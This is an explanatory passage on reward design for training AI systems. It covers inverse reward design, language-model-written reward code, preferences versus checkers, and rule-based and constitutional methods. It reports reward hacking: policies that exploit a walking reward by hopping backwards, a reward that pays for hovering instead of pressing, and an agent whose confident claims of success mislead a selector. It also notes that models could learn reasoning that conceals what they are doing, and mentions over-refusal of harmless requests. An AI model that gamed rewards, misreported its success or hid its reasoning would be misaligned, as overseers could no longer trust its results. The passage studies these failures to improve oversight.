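Another response is to build a system that expects its reward to be incomplete. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, introduced, the system treats the written reward as evidence of what its author wants. The method assumes that people tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. If the true reward has weights *w\**, the probability that its author writes down the weights *w̃* for a training environment *M̃* is

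$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here ξ is a run that the robot produces in *M̃* when it follows *w̃*, φ(ξ) lists the features of that run, such as the number of steps on grass, and β is the author's assumed competence. The method then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each possible *w\** given the reward the author wrote.

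In one example, a robot's reward favours reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The person who wrote the reward tested it on maps without lava, but the robot later meets some. Suppose three candidates for the true reward differ only in whether they give lava −10, 0 or +10. The robot's behaviour on the maps without lava would be equally good under all three, so the written reward is no evidence for one over another. A candidate that favoured walking on grass becomes less likely, because the robot avoided grass in training. The robot is therefore confident about grass but uncertain about lava, and if it plans for the worst plausible candidate, it goes round the lava.

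In simulated grid worlds, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. They did so even when they received only raw sensor readings and had no feature for lava, though the task became much harder when the reward relied on a classifier trained only on grass, dirt and targets. The same caution would keep a robot away from an unexpected pot of gold. The method must solve a planning problem many times, which limits it to small environments. The researchers also generated the written rewards themselves instead of asking people for them.

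The experts' results partly support the assumption, since many of their rewards worked in the easy layouts and failed in the hard ones. But the method treats design errors as random, and ranking states one by one is a systematic error.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method that searches for environments likely to reveal a fault in the current reward, then uses them to get more information from the designer. In one case, the autonomous car crashed on an almost empty road with only two other cars. The search helped simulated designers more than choosing environments at random or by apparent difficulty.

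### How a language model writes the code

Language models can now write and revise reward code by trial and error. Text2Reward and Eureka, both from 2024, established this approach. Text2Reward gave a model the task description and a hand-written summary of the environment. In one version, the model revised the code after a person commented on videos of the result. Eureka gave the model the environment's source code, had it write a batch of reward programs, and used the training results to choose among them.

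*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, illustrates the loop with one round of Eureka on a task where a robot arm has to press a button:

1. **Generate.** The model wrote eight reward functions.
2. **Screen.** All eight passed automatic checks for errors.
3. **Train.** The system trained a separate policy on each reward for a million steps.
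4. **Evaluate.** The best policy succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none.
5. **Select.** Eureka kept the reward behind the best policy.
6. **Revise.** The model received a record of how each part of that reward, such as the parts for reaching and pressing, had changed during training, and wrote a new version.

Some of the spread between 0% and 89% could be luck in training. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separated this luck from differences between the generated programs on a grid task where the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The standard deviation in success was 47.5 percentage points between programs, but only 0.3 points between training runs on the same program, so an overseer who generates one program and trains on it takes a large gamble. Training luck mattered more on tasks with continuous movement.

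Much of the early systems' code didn't run. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared four systems, including their own, CARD, on 12 robot tasks. Three of the four systems used a 2023 version of GPT-4.

| System | Programs that failed to run | Tokens used per task |
|---|---|---|
| Text2Reward, without human comments | 48% | 1,724 |
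| Eureka | 17% | 662,883 |
| CARD | 12% | 14,182 |
| Language to Rewards | 6% | 2,311 |

Language to Rewards failed least often because its model only sets the weights of reward terms that people have written. Text2Reward often failed because its code used variables that didn't exist.

CARD also screens rewards for quality by storing successful and failed runs from earlier rounds and checking whether a new reward ranks the successes higher. If the reward gets too many of these comparisons wrong, the model has to revise it before any more training. CARD compares the average reward per step, because failed runs often last longer and can collect a larger total. This screening takes little compute, but it can only catch faults that show up in the stored runs. A related check in the 2026 benchmark tested whether a reward scored an expert demonstration higher than random behaviour, and it rejected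 none of about 600 candidates.

Reward code that runs can still make training worse. On one grid task, Wang and colleagues found that agents succeeded 38% of the time with a reward the model had written in a single attempt, and 64% of the time with no shaping at all. Two faults recurred. One was "reward flooding", in which bonuses for intermediate steps pile up while the task stays unfinished. In the other, the code relies on a wrong interpretation of an input. Giving the model diagnoses of these faults and having it revise the code seemed to work very well, raising success on the key-and-door task to 97.6%, from 2.3% without shaping. But when the model had a full description of the inputs and a warning about the same faults before its first attempt, revision had no reliable advantage in any of six comparisons. A good description and a list of known mistakes may therefore give much of the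 benefit without repeated revision.

### Comparing the methods on equal terms

Many later systems use more elaborate searches. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) arranges the candidates in a tree, so that the search can return to an earlier branch, and reports better results than earlier systems on 17 control tasks. Such claims are hard to compare because each paper uses its own model, tasks and training set-up.

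The 2026 benchmark rebuilt 14 methods in shared code and compared six of them on 21 simulated tasks. In ten tasks a robot arm handles objects, in four a robot assists a person, for example by scratching an itch, and in two a humanoid must walk or crawl. The other five are standard control problems such as hopping. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search produced eight rewards in each of five rounds and trained 40 policies, except CARD, which trained four.

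REvolve, which evolves several separate populations of rewards, did best on every group of tasks except the humanoid ones, where a method called RDA was ahead. REvolve originally used people's preferences to choose between rewards, but here rewards were chosen using the benchmark's own measures. None of the other methods, including RF-Agent, consistently beat the rest. This isn't a perfect retest of RF-Agent, since the benchmark cut its search from 11 rounds to five.

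The researchers also switched on 30 design choices one at a time, using Eureka, RDA and CARD as starting points. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the last version
- giving the model a summary of the evaluation
- ranking candidates by whether the policy completed the task
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt

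The other 26 choices, including tips on reward writing and access to the environment's source code, had no clear benefit. Many of these results are inconclusive, so they don't show that the choices are useless. With 30 choices tested at the usual 95% level, luck alone would produce about one false success, so luck is unlikely to explain all four successes.

The researchers then tried 24 variations of RDA on four robot-arm tasks to build a simple recipe. The best, ERA-U, has the model explain its design before writing the code, and it keeps the current reward unless a new one scores higher. It also keeps the highest-scoring version of each policy, asks a judge model twice for a finely graded score, and gives the judge numerical data along with the video. A second recipe, ERA-S, differs only in ranking candidates by the reference reward, the hand-written reward that comes with each task.

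ERA-S ranked first overall and ERA-U second, including when the researchers excluded every task they had used during development. The paper is inconsistent about whether ERA-U beat REvolve. The lead is more convincing for ERA-S because nobody tuned ERA-S separately.

With a budget of 16 candidates, Eureka did about equally well on seven of the ten robot-arm tasks whether it generated all 16 at once or one at a time with feedback. Feedback helped on the other three, which were not already easy. Revision didn't bring the generated rewards closer to the reference rewards, and closer rewards didn't produce better policies, so an overseer can't judge generated code by its resemblance to an expert's.

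Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, report a much larger effect from keeping a history. Their system records every earlier attempt along with a judge model's comments on video. On three tasks that required a particular gait, removing the record cut average accuracy from 51% to 11%, and removing the video comments as well cut it to 2%. But they repeated only the final evaluation, not the search, so some of the difference may be due to chance in which programs the model wrote.

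### High scores and strange gaits

All the benchmark's rankings depend on its scores, so two of the researchers checked the scores by watching 257 clips of trained policies and rating how fully each policy completed its task. For most of the clips they also rated how natural the behaviour looked. The table gives the rank correlation between their completion ratings and the score, where 1 means the two orders are identical.

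| Tasks | Clips | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm handling objects | 79 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| Standard control | 41 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assisting a person | 70 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| Humanoid | 67 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

The two low figures seem to have different causes. In the assistance tasks, the raters often couldn't tell from the videos whether the tool was touching the person, or how hard. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on its reference reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

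In the humanoid tasks, the score was flawed. Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. For walking, that reward favours an upright posture, a forward speed near one metre per second and low effort. The researchers wrote two simple scripts that earned about as much by hopping while facing backwards and by rocking in place. People had written this reward, and most of the methods used it to choose between candidates, so automating the reward code left a human error in the standard used to judge it.

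Both raters co-wrote the paper and knew its purpose. On the clips they both rated, their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. The ratings are still enough to establish that some high-scoring policies behave strangely, and the two scripts prove, without relying on ratings, that the reward can be exploited.

This evidence is too limited to show how common the problem is. If the nine policies were independent, finding the problem in all nine would put the true share above 72% with 95% confidence, but they come from only two tasks. The correlation of 0.26 is also hard to interpret, because the raters gave the humanoid clips an average of only 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves little variation in the ratings. An unnatural gait also isn't always a failure, since an overseer who only wants a parcel moved may not mind it, though one who wants a robot to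 walk among people probably will.

Judge models don't remove the need for such checks. On high-scoring policies, the benchmark's judge differed from the score by 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. In the evaluation by Sadikoglu and colleagues, three judge models gave one robot meant to trot an average of 3.94 out of 5, although it scored 0% on a measure that combined survival, speed, leg coordination and smoothness. People preferred the gaits from the paper's system in 51% to 63% of comparisons that had a winner, but the paper doesn't report how many people took part.

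### What to inspect in generated reward code

Some faults are visible before anyone trains a policy. Here is a made-up reward for pressing a button:

```python
def reward(s):
    near = 1.0 - s.hand_to_button            # distance in metres
    done = 10.0 if s.button_pressed else 0.0
    return near + done
```

This reward function can favour hovering near the button over pressing it, even though it rewards getting close and gives more for success. Suppose the run ends when the arm presses the button and otherwise lasts 500 steps. A hand that hovers two centimetres away earns 0.98 × 500 = 490, while one that presses the button on step 50 earns at most 60. Rewarding the reduction in distance since the previous step fixes this, because hovering then earns nothing.

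Knox and colleagues list eight sanity checks for rewards. Together with the failures above, they suggest what an overseer should look at:

- **The meaning of each input.** The overseer should check units, indices and directions against the environment's documentation, since the model may have guessed them.
- **Totals over whole runs.** It takes a few minutes to add up the reward for doing nothing, failing halfway, succeeding, and repeating whichever step pays best. If the order is wrong, the code is wrong. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a metric, which is only as reliable as the preferences people give it.
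- **The risk that the weights imply.** The indifference formula gives the failure rate at which the reward still prefers acting to doing nothing.
- **Outcomes and training aids.** These belong in separate functions, so that the model can revise the shaping without changing the measure of success.
- **Missing and duplicated quantities.** If the code never reads contact force, the policy can press as hard as it likes at no cost. If two terms measure the same damage, the policy pays for it twice.
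- **The training set-up.** The discount factor, algorithm, run length and conditions for ending a run should be on file with the code, because a reward that works with one combination may fail with another.

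## Direct comparisons of code and checkers with preference labels

Reward code can pass every inspection and still work less well than preference labels would on the same task. Several experiments from 2024 to 2026 compare the two. In many of them, the labels came from a language model, a hand-written score or a set of software tests rather than from people, so an overseer considering human raters can learn less from the results.

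### Preferences, scores and code in four domains

In the broadest comparison, from 2024, Klissarov and colleagues had language models produce rewards in several forms, trained policies on each, and averaged the results over ten training runs. The tasks came from small web pages with boxes to tick and fields to fill in, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack, and MetaWorld, where a simulated robot arm does things like open a drawer.

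To give preferences, a model chose which of two moments from a task showed more progress, and a reward model learned from these choices. To give scores, the model rated a single moment from 0 to 5, and the policy trained on that score. To give feedback as code, the model wrote a reward program.

Only preferences worked in all four domains. Scores did nearly as well on the web pages but fell far behind on harder tasks such as NetHack. How well code worked depended on whether the environment supplied symbolic features for it to read. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes the same dependence in reward programs generally.

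An appendix examines when code catches up on the robot arm tasks:

| Reward | Model | Extra help | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, from camera images | GPT-4o | none | 0% |
| Code, from camera images | GPT-4o | an expert demonstration | 79% |
| Code, from the robot's own state readings | Llama 3 70B | none | 0% |
| Code, from the robot's own state readings | Llama 3 70B | background knowledge | 10% |
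| Code, from the robot's own state readings | GPT-4o | none | 5% |
| Code, from the robot's own state readings | GPT-4o | background knowledge | 76% |
| Preferences, from camera images | PaliGemma | none listed | 72% |

The three highest figures, 79%, 76% and 72%, are effectively tied because their margins of error are six to eight points. Code reached that level only with a strong model and either a demonstration or background knowledge about the environment. The preferences came from PaliGemma, a much smaller open model.

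The preference results probably relied on extra information too. On one of the three robot tasks, sweeping an object into a hole, preferences led to only 15% success until the researchers fine-tuned PaliGemma on about 100 captioned images. With 15% on that task, the other two would need almost perfect success to bring the average to 72%, so the average probably includes the result after fine-tuning. In Wordle, the preferences also depended on the model's background knowledge. When the researchers changed what the game's colours mean, the model's choices became a poor guide to good play until the prompt explained the new rules.

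Another weakness appeared in NetHack. When the researchers asked for preferences that would encourage exploration, performance collapsed if they collected all the labels before training. It recovered when they collected new labels during training and gave the reward model a sequence of moments instead of a single one. Christiano and colleagues had found that labels from human raters also needed to be refreshed during training.

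This experiment is a weaker test of ratings than it appears, because the model that gave the preferences worked from a written goal. For NetHack, the goal was to prefer agents that maximise the game score. Both methods therefore start from a written goal, and they differ in whether a model applies it to examples or turns it into code. The results also predate current models, which write much better reward code than GPT-4o did. The 0% and 5% for unaided code would probably be higher today, though code still can't score information missing from its inputs.

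### Preferences that choose between programs

An overseer can combine the two forms by using preferences to select reward programs instead of to train a reward model. In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 writes six reward programs and the system trains a policy on each. A person watches videos of the six policies and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 then receives the programs behind those two videos, along with a record of how their parts changed during training, and writes six new ones. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five round winners.

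The method needs few comparisons. Finding the best of K videos takes K − 1 comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining videos takes K − 2. Over N rounds, with N − 1 more comparisons to choose between the winners, the total is

$$Q = N\left[(K-1)+(K-2)\right] + (N-1) = 2N(K-1) - 1$$

With K = 6 and N = 5, that is 5 × 9 + 4 = 49.

Yu and colleagues compared ICPL on nine simulated tasks with three conventional methods that train a reward model on preferences. All the methods tied on the two easiest tasks. The table gives the scores on five of the others, showing only the best conventional method for each. "No feedback" means GPT-4 wrote the same number of programs without any preferences.

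| Task | Conventional, 49 queries | Conventional, 15,000 queries | No feedback | ICPL, 49 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 |
| Humanoid | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 |
| Robot arm and cabinet | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shadow robot hand | 0.26 | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 |
| Allegro robot hand | 0.20 | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that their method reduces human effort by a factor of at least 30, but most of its advantage over the conventional methods doesn't come from preferences. On all seven tasks where the scores differed, code that GPT-4 wrote with no feedback beat the conventional methods that used 15,000 queries. GPT-4 had a description of the task and the environment's code, while a conventional reward model starts with neither. The effect of the 49 queries is the difference between the last two columns, which ranges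 from zero for the cabinet to 40% for the Shadow hand.

The way the paper reports scores also favours ICPL over the conventional methods. It gives the best of five runs for every method, but each ICPL run trains 30 policies and each conventional run trains one, so ICPL's score is the best of 150 policies rather than five. The no-feedback version has the same advantage, so comparing ICPL with it is fairer.

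Most of the labels were simulated as well. For each task, a hand-written score picked the best and worst programs without error. When five volunteers gave the preferences instead, the ant scored 11.14, the humanoid 8.39 and the Shadow hand 10.74. These are above the scores without feedback, but on every task the volunteers tried, the gain was smaller than one standard deviation of the runs without feedback, so this is weak evidence that real people's choices helped.

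The case for human preferences is stronger for a task without an obvious formula. Yu and colleagues asked for a humanoid that jumps like a person. Reward programs usually produced a robot that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which would satisfy a simple measure of height. In the first round, a volunteer passed over these jumps and chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground, an attempt that a height score would have discarded. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before taking off. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred this jump to the best one from the runs without feedback. The vote compared only two videos, so it doesn't show how reliably the method would produce such a jump again.

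REvolve, one of the systems in the 2026 benchmark of reward-writing methods, started from the same idea. In the original version (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024), people watched pairs of 30- to 40-second clips, chose the better one, and ticked boxes for what they liked or wanted improved. The system used Elo ratings to convert these choices into a fitness score for each reward program. GPT-4 then changed one part of a successful program or combined parts of two, and the system kept the new program only if it scored at least its group's average.

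Hazra and colleagues argue that methods like Eureka have a chicken-and-egg problem, since they need a hand-written measure of success to choose between programs. Anyone who could write a good measure could probably have written a good reward. They report that their method did better at driving, humanoid running and door opening than the systems they compared it with. Human judges could also have caught the backwards hopping that earned high scores in the 2026 benchmark.

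Both methods need a lot of computing time for each human choice, because they must train a policy for every candidate before anyone can watch it. ICPL's volunteers waited several hours between rounds. *PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the wait by assuming some preferences in advance. It ranks programs by how often they score an expert's recorded run above other recorded runs and noisy copies of that run. This requires an expert's run, but no training or raters.

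### Turning spoken-style requests into code

When people choose between videos, a model learns which behaviour they liked but not why. In *ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people watched a robot arm and then described what they wanted in their own words. For example, "Way too fast. Let's slow it down" became a penalty of 0.5 whenever the measured speed exceeded 0.02.

A language model rewrites the person's request using the earlier ones and a description of what the robot did. For instance, "Actually red" becomes an instruction to put the red cube on the bottom instead of the purple one. The model then plans the task in stages, and another model writes the reward code. The system trains policies on several versions of the code, and the person picks a favourite.

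Srivastava and colleagues tested this on 116 requests, in 35 sequences of two to four. The two main results measure different things:

- **Success.** The robot achieved the goal in the generated code 87% of the time on average.
- **Satisfaction.** People were satisfied with the result for 86% of their requests.

A robot can succeed at the wrong goal, so its success rate alone is weak evidence that people got what they asked for. When the researchers removed the step that rewrites requests, the success rate seemed to improve because this version often made only small changes to the previous reward. The robot did well on an old goal while ignoring the new request.

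Satisfaction was 33% higher with ROSETTA than with Eureka and Text2Reward, but the test suited ROSETTA because each system got only one round to respond to each request, and the other two were built to refine a fixed goal over several rounds. ROSETTA had no advantage on requests that corrected how the robot performed an existing goal. Letting people choose between policies also raised the 86% figure, so it reflects a combination of written feedback, code and a preference.

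The paper appeared at a 2026 conference, but its system used GPT-4o and o1-mini, which are now old models. It is good evidence that casual language can be turned into usable reward code. However, it didn't compare that code with a reward model trained on the same people's ratings, so it doesn't show whether ratings would have done better.

### Tests and learned selectors for software agents

Software allows a closer comparison because a program can run the output. An agent can make many attempts at fixing a bug, and a selector then picks one to submit. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of selector on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that people have checked. Their agent made 26 attempts at each problem.

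The test-based selector used the project's existing tests and new ones written by a model, and chose the attempt that passed the most. The learned selector was a language model trained to estimate the chance that a new attempt is correct, using examples of correct and incorrect attempts.

| Way of choosing | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| A single attempt | 34.4% |
| Test-based selector | 43.7% |
| Learned selector | 42.8% |
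| Both selectors | 51.0% |
| A perfect selector | 64.4% |

The tests alone added 9.3 points to the score of a single attempt, and the learned selector alone added 8.4. Together they added 16.6, nearly the sum of the two gains, which suggests they mostly helped on different problems.

Jain and colleagues found why each selector stopped improving. On most problems, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the best-ranked correct attempts from incorrect ones, so many attempts tied. On a few problems, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect attempts and failed correct ones. The learned selector could separate ties but relied heavily on the agent's commentary, so an agent that confidently claims success can mislead it. Its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6% when it was given only the finished code change, although that change alone determines whether the bug is fixed.

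The combined selector keeps only the attempts that the learned selector ranks highest. It then adds each attempt's learned score, which lies between 0 and 1, to the number of tests it passes, and selects the attempt with the highest total. The learned score therefore only breaks ties between attempts that pass the same number of tests. For example, an attempt that passes nine tests with a learned score of 0.1 totals 9.1 and ranks above one that passes eight with a score of 0.9, which totals 8.9. Skipping the initial cut reduced the result from 51.0% to 49.8%.

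By December 2025, learned selectors had improved enough to beat test-based ones without help from tests. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained a selector to choose among 32 attempts per problem from two stronger agents. With the weaker agent, Qwen3-Coder-Flash, its choices solved 62.0% of the problems, compared with 54.6% for the best test-based selector. With Qwen3-Coder-Max, the figures were 74.6% and 67.6%. A single attempt by Qwen3-Coder-Max already solved 67.0%, so selecting by tests added almost nothing. The near-tie from earlier in 2025 is therefore out of date, although this comparison tested each selector alone and did not measure how much tests would add to the better learned one.

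Shum and colleagues also used the learned model as a reward in training. Their combined reward was

$$r = s + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the tests pass} \\ -0.5 & \text{if the attempt is unfinished} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *s* is the learned score between 0 and 1. An attempt that passes the tests earns between 1 and 2, while one that finishes but fails earns between 0 and 1. The learned score can therefore rank two failures but can't lift a failure above a pass. The combined reward reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The learned score alone made faster progress early on but finished behind the combination. The combination also came first on four other benchmarks, by margins of one to three points.

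A learned model that selects well can still be a bad reward for training. Shum and colleagues found two models that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training went smoothly with one and collapsed with the other. The model that failed gave overlapping scores to correct and incorrect attempts, and its confidence didn't match how often it was right. On a benchmark of terminal tasks, the agent scored 15.0% with a poorly calibrated model and 30.0% with tests alone.

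Shum and colleagues labelled their training examples by running tests rather than collecting human ratings, so their model learned to predict test results when no tests are available. They found that it needed more than 20,000 examples to choose reliably among attempts, and that models trained on fewer than 5,000 sometimes chose worse as the number of attempts grew. If the tests all miss the same kind of error, the learned model will probably miss it too.

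### The claim of 81% fewer violations

*CAPE* (Ball, 2025) has the largest reported win for written rules over preferences. Superficial Labs, which published the paper, promotes the method. In CAPE, a language model turns each answer into a structured record and a program checks the record against written rules. The system corrects answers that fail, checks them again, and trains on those that pass.

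Ball tested whether models gave a calculator the exact number they had computed, avoided unsafe commands in code, and cited a supplied document for every factual claim. After CAPE training, 2.5% of answers broke a rule, compared with 13.1% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. But the test counted violations of the same rules CAPE trained on, which gives CAPE a large advantage over a method that has to infer the rules from people's choices.

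In a further experiment, Ball converted the program's verdicts into preference pairs and used those for DPO, and violations fell to 5.8%. So 7.3 of the 10.6 points came from replacing human labels with the program's verdicts, while still training on preferences. The remaining 3.3 points came with the correction step, and only when a leading commercial model created the records. When an open model created them, CAPE's violation rate was 5.6%, about the same as DPO on the program's verdicts.

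The paper also claims that written rules remove disagreement. Five annotators judged 500 answers in three ways, and the table gives their chance-corrected agreement (kappa):

| What the annotators did | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Answered a general question, such as whether medical advice is good | 0.42 |
| Answered a specific one, such as whether it recommends only approved drugs and flags risks | 0.73 |
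| Ran the rule-checking program and reported the result | 0.98 |

The last figure shows only that the program gives repeatable results, since five people running a checker that accepts every answer would also agree. The rise from 0.42 to 0.73 is more meaningful because people were still judging, but they were answering a narrower question. Advice can recommend an approved drug, mention its risks and still be bad for the patient.

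Ball's cost comparison contains an arithmetic error. It puts the preference labels for 10,000 examples at $50,000 to $150,000, but at the stated $5 to $15 per comparison and five comparisons per example, they would cost $250,000 to $750,000. The error understates CAPE's advantage, but it is still a reason to be cautious about the paper's claim that CAPE costs 5 to 20 times less.

Combining the methods gave the most balanced result. CAPE followed by DPO had a violation rate of 2.9%, slightly worse than CAPE alone. But people preferred its answers 63.7% of the time, compared with 56.1% for CAPE and 52.4% for DPO. Even Ball, who has an interest in replacing preferences, recommends keeping them for qualities such as humour and good prose.

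### When each form won

Code and checkers worked best when a program could read everything the goal referred to, such as the number sent to a calculator. They also worked well when a model already had enough information about the task to write a useful reward without feedback. Preference labels worked best when the program lacked the features it needed, as in NetHack, or when nobody had a formula for the desired quality, as with a natural jump. During 2025, learned selectors went from matching tests at choosing between software fixes to outperforming them by a wide margin.

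Combining a checker with a learned judge often works better than using either alone because they make different mistakes. Suppose half of an agent's attempts are right. A checker accepts 95% of the right attempts and 20% of the wrong ones, so about 83% of the attempts it accepts are right. A learned judge accepts 80% of the right attempts and 20% of the wrong ones, so 80% of the attempts it accepts are right. If their errors are independent and an attempt must pass both, they accept 76% of the right attempts and 4% of the wrong ones. Then 95% of accepted attempts are right, though almost a quarter of the right attempts are rejected. If the judge accepts every wrong attempt that the checker accepts, adding the judge removes none of those errors.

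How the two forms are combined also matters. In the software training and in CAPE, the checker set a minimum standard, and preferences or learned scores mainly distinguished between outputs that were otherwise equal. For translating code between programming languages, the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) similarly recommends test results as the main reward, with preference terms for secondary goals such as efficiency.

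Simply adding a learned reward to a program's reward is riskier. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses preferences to learn a correction to existing reward code. In one walking task, a language model had written code that penalised moving faster than one metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, although neither was a mistake in that task. The learned correction had to cancel these penalties before it could improve anything, which used up some of the preference labels.

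## Writing principles and rubrics for a model to apply

When nobody can write code to check a requirement, an overseer can describe it in words and have a judge model apply the description. The judge can use it to label pairs of replies or score single replies. In some methods, the trained model also reads the description.

### Critique, revision and AI labels

Constitutional AI, the 2022 method of Bai and colleagues, uses its principles in two stages. It starts from a model trained only to be helpful, which will also help with harmful requests. In the first stage, this model answers a harmful request, critiques its answer against a randomly drawn principle and revises it. After several rounds, the researchers fine-tune the model on the revisions. In the shop, an agent that had refunded the kettle early would critique its reply against the principle about giving customers the refunds they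 are entitled to. It would note that this customer wasn't entitled to one yet and rewrite the reply as a polite refusal.

The second stage produces preference labels. The fine-tuned model writes two replies, and a judge model answers a multiple-choice question about which one fits a principle better. The label is the probability the judge gives each answer, such as 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. A reward model then trains on these labels together with human labels for helpfulness.

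When the judge reasoned in writing before answering, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so Bai and colleagues limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of 4.6 between the two rewards, while a label of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of only 0.4. The limit therefore also reduces the damage when the judge is confident in a misreading. Even so, too much training led to harsh replies and stock phrases of reassurance, and the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage an accusatory tone.

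An overseer who changes a principle can have a model relabel every pair for the price of the computing time, instead of paying people to look at the pairs again. But the reward model still learns only from preferences, and the labels don't record which words of the principle decided a case.

### Adding up small propositions

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a case where relabelling was the problem. Some of their annotators had favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no help to people in other countries. The researchers' method breaks the desired behaviour into small propositions about a reply, such as "it apologises" or "it judges the user". A judge model estimates the probability *p* that each proposition is true, and the reward adds these up:

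$$R = R_{\text{help}} + \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

*R*<sub>help</sub> comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness preferences. The method fits the weights *w* so that replies that follow the rules score higher than those that break them.

Suppose a user asks for a forged receipt, and the rules call for a short, polite refusal. With made-up weights of 1 for an apology, 2 for a clear refusal and −2 for judging the user, two replies might score as follows:

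| Reply | Apology | Refusal | Judges the user | Rules | Helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 2.87 | 0.40 | 3.27 |
| Long lecture | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 1.50 | 1.76 |

The reward model by itself would have ranked the lecture higher. Each part of the score is visible, so an engineer can see why the order changed and adjust one proposition while leaving the others as they are.

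Mu and colleagues measured safety and usefulness with an F1 score, which combines the share of replies that avoid unsafe content with the share of harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse. The model trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human safety labels, which lost points mainly by refusing harmless requests. The method still used a few hundred human-labelled replies to tune the judge's prompts. It suits refusals unusually well because a handful of propositions can describe a good refusal.

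### Teaching a model to reason from the rules

Neither of these methods requires showing the model the rules, since the rules only affect its rewards. Deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024, teaches the model the text of the rules. A reasoning model receives a request along with the relevant safety rules, reasons about how they apply, and answers. A judge model that also has the rules discards poor examples. The researchers then remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason from them without being given them.

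The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a judge scores the model's answer against the rules without seeing its reasoning. Guan and colleagues hid the reasoning because rewarding it for looking good could teach the model to write reasoning that conceals what it is doing.

A model that knows the rules can apply them to a request unlike any in training, and an overseer can read its reasoning to find out which rule it misunderstood. The evidence that learning from written rules works better than learning from preference labels is indirect. Guan and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 with models such as GPT-4o, but o1 also reasons more before it answers, so those comparisons don't isolate the effect of learning from the rules.

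### A checklist for every request

General rules can't cover the details of a particular request, such as a translation into Spanish or a limit of 100 words. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a model write a separate checklist for each of 130,000 user requests. The model read replies of varying quality, wrote a checklist of the ways they could fail, and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. Checklists made this way led to better results on two of three benchmarks than checklists written from the request alone, and tied on the third.

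A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, then scored two replies to each request 25 times on every item, and the researchers averaged the scores. When Qwen was confident that code could test an item exactly, it also wrote a program to do so, and the program's result counted as much as Qwen's score. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and used them for DPO. The model was therefore still trained on preferences between replies, which were based on the written criteria.

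Viswanathan and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on pairs chosen by two leading reward models, and on pairs chosen by the same judge without a checklist:

| Source of the preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
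| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge and code with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The FollowBench column shows the share of replies that met every constraint, and the AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length. On a fifth benchmark, IFEval, checklists raised the average from 77.3 to 78.6, while the alternatives lowered it.

Checklists were the only feedback that improved the model on all five benchmarks, but the paper's title is too strong. InFoBench and FollowBench score a reply requirement by requirement, much as a checklist does. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which ask for an overall preference, the Skywork reward model did better. The clearer result is in the last two rows of the table, where adding checklists and their programs, with the same judge, gained between 3.6 and 8.0 points on every benchmark shown.

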